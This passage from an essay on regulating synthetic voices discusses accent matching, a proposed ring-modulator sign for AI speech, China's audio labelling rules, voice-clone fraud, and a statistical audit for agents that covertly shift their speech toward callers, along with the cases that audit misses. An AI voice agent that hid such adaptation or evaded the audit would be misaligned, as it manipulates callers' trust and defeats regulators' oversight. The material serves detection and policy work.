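A more serious objection is that strict rules could leave only prestige accents in use. A cautious legal department might decide that any regional voice is a risk and use standard southern English for everyone. Listeners who already hear too few voices like their own would then hear even fewer. Regulators can reduce this danger by banning companies from matching a voice's accent to the caller's, while still allowing regional accents. A bank could, for example, assign voices at random from ten accents,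 so that callers in Barnsley and Brighton would each hear a Yorkshire voice about one time in ten. Anyone who couldn't follow the voice could ask for another.

### Making every machine sound like one

The broadest limit would make synthetic speech recognisable by ear. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, the effect that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%.

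A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone. Multiplying two tones produces their sum and difference, so for a part of the voice at 200 Hz and a modulator at 30 Hz:

cos(2π·200t) × cos(2π·30t) = ½ cos(2π·170t) + ½ cos(2π·230t)

A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has energy at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. The modulator adds energy at 170, 230, 370, 430 Hz and so on. These added frequencies don't fit the original series and sound harsh or metallic. At 20% strength, most of the original voice remains.

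The voice effect that Schneier and Raghavan propose works in any language and on clips as short as one second. Unlike a spoken notice, it lasts for the whole call. It also needs little computing power, and they demonstrated it with a 50-line program that an AI model wrote.

They also maintain that it doesn't make speech harder to understand, but they report no listening test, and some readers who commented on the essay disagreed. One with slightly impaired hearing found the stronger sample "almost too garbled to understand". Several thought the samples sounded like a poor connection or heavily compressed audio. These few comments may not be representative, but sounding like a poor connection is a serious problem for phone calls, because a caller who blames the line won't realise that she is talking to a machine. Schneier and Raghavan expect people to learn the sign quickly, which might happen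 if every company used the same one.

The sign would leave group markers in place because it doesn't change vowels or intonation. A robotic voice could still have a recognisable Barnsley accent. This limit would only stop an accent from gaining trust by making a machine seem human. It is the strongest limit in the table because it affects every synthetic voice, but a bank could comply with it and still match accents on every call.

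The rule would also have to exempt people who speak through a device. Weinberg waited more than ten years for a voice that sounded Argentine, and it would be cruel to then make that voice sound robotic.

China already requires AI audio to carry an audible label, though not a change to the voice itself. The standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, allows either a spoken label or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The label can come at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. For customer service and voice assistants, the beginning and end are those of one "round of interaction", so every exchange might need a label.

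The Morse code rhythm wouldn't be enough by itself in the EU, and listeners who don't know Morse will learn nothing from it, at least until it becomes familiar. An appendix to the Chinese standard lists voice editing that significantly alters "personal identity characteristics" among the typical uses for labels. That could include accent conversion.

Schneier and Raghavan accept that fraudsters will ignore the rule, but reply that the same is true of any security standard and that most synthetic speech will come from large companies' popular services. One of their readers went further, objecting that marking honest companies' voices could leave people more vulnerable to criminals.

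Suppose that of 100 natural-sounding callers who say they are from a bank, 50 are people, 45 are honest AI agents and 5 are fraudsters' AI agents. If the honest agents start to sound robotic, 55 natural-sounding callers remain, 50 of them people. The chance that a natural-sounding caller is a person rises from 50% to 91%, but the chance that the caller is a fraudster's AI agent also rises, from 5% to 9%. Listeners would have reason to be both more confident that such a caller is human and more careful, but many would probably become more confident without becoming more careful.

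No limit on companies' voices can stop this kind of fraud, and restrictions on voice software may not help much either. According to Székely and colleagues, ten minutes of ordinary recorded speech can be enough for a modern system to reproduce a group's way of speaking. The better defence is still to hang up and ring the number on the card.

### An audit for hidden adaptation

A bank may say, and even believe, that its agent keeps one accent throughout. An auditor with recordings could check whether the agent's speech shifts towards that of its callers. Linguists have measured similar shifts in conversations between people, and Székely and colleagues cite 2011 work on this by Rivka Levitan and Julia Hirschberg.

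The auditor would take, say, the first and last minute of each call and measure the same features of both speakers. These could include pitch in semitones, speed in syllables per second, and a few accent features, such as the length of the vowel in "bath" or the share of statements that end in a rise. For each feature:

distance = |agent's value − caller's value|

change = late distance − early distance

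A negative change means that the two speakers have become more alike. But this can happen by accident. An agent may always slow down at the end because it is reading out a reference number, which will bring it closer to every slow talker. To allow for this, the auditor also pairs each agent recording with a caller from a different call and repeats the calculation. The agent can't have adapted to somebody it never spoke to, so:

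adaptation = average change in real calls − average change in re-paired calls

The next table gives invented speaking speeds, in syllables per second, for three calls. Each caller's speed stays the same. One agent shifts its speed halfway towards each caller's, and the other slows down by the same amount for every caller.

| Call | Caller | Both agents, early | Adapting agent, late | Slowing agent, late |
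|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The adapting agent's early distances are 2, 1 and 0, which average 1. Its late distances are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. Pairing each agent recording with the other two callers gives six false pairs, whose distances average 1 both early and late.

| | Adapting agent | Slowing agent |
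|---|---|---|
| Average change in real calls | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| Average change in re-paired calls | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Adaptation | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Both agents end up closer to their callers, but only one has adapted to them. Three calls are too few to rule out chance. With several hundred, the auditor could re-pair the callers at random 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those random pairings showed a fall in distance as large as the actual fall, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

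Real callers complicate this because they adapt to machines too. If the first caller sped up from 3 to 4 while the agent stayed at 5, the distance would halve. Re-pairing cancels out the caller's movement when the agent sounds the same on every call, but not necessarily when the bank uses several voices. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the caller's early value in both distances, so that only the agent's movement counts.

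The auditor should re-pair complaints with complaints and card queries with card queries, because a caller and an agent who are both reading out card numbers will both slow down. The auditor should also report each feature separately, since an average could hide a change in accent if pitch stayed steady. The list of features should be short and fixed in advance, because testing 20 at the usual 5% level can be expected to produce about one false alarm.

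The audit misses a voice that the bank matched to the caller before the call began. Suppose three callers speak at 3, 4 and 5 syllables per second, and the agent starts at each caller's rate and stays there. The distance between their rates is zero both early and late in the call, so the change is zero and the agent passes. The auditor can catch this by comparing the early distances, which average 0 in the real calls and 1.33 in the re-paired ones. The same comparison works for accents, but only if the calls come from different regions. If every caller is from Barnsley and every agent has a Barnsley accent, re-pairing them doesn't change the distance.

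To test whether a bank fits its synthetic voice to the caller, an auditor could ring with the same questions in a Yorkshire accent and a southern one, from accounts with different addresses, and compare the voices that answer. Székely and colleagues point out that current software can transfer a way of speaking to a different voice, so one synthetic caller could speak in both accents, as in a matched-guise experiment with the bank's system in place of human listeners.

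Some cases would still go undetected. The agent might match a feature that nobody measured, or say "nowt" to some callers and "nothing" to others, which an audit of sounds alone would miss. The bank might also have tested fifty voices and used the one that sold the most savings accounts for everyone. That voice wouldn't adapt to anybody, and only the bank's own records would show how it was chosen.
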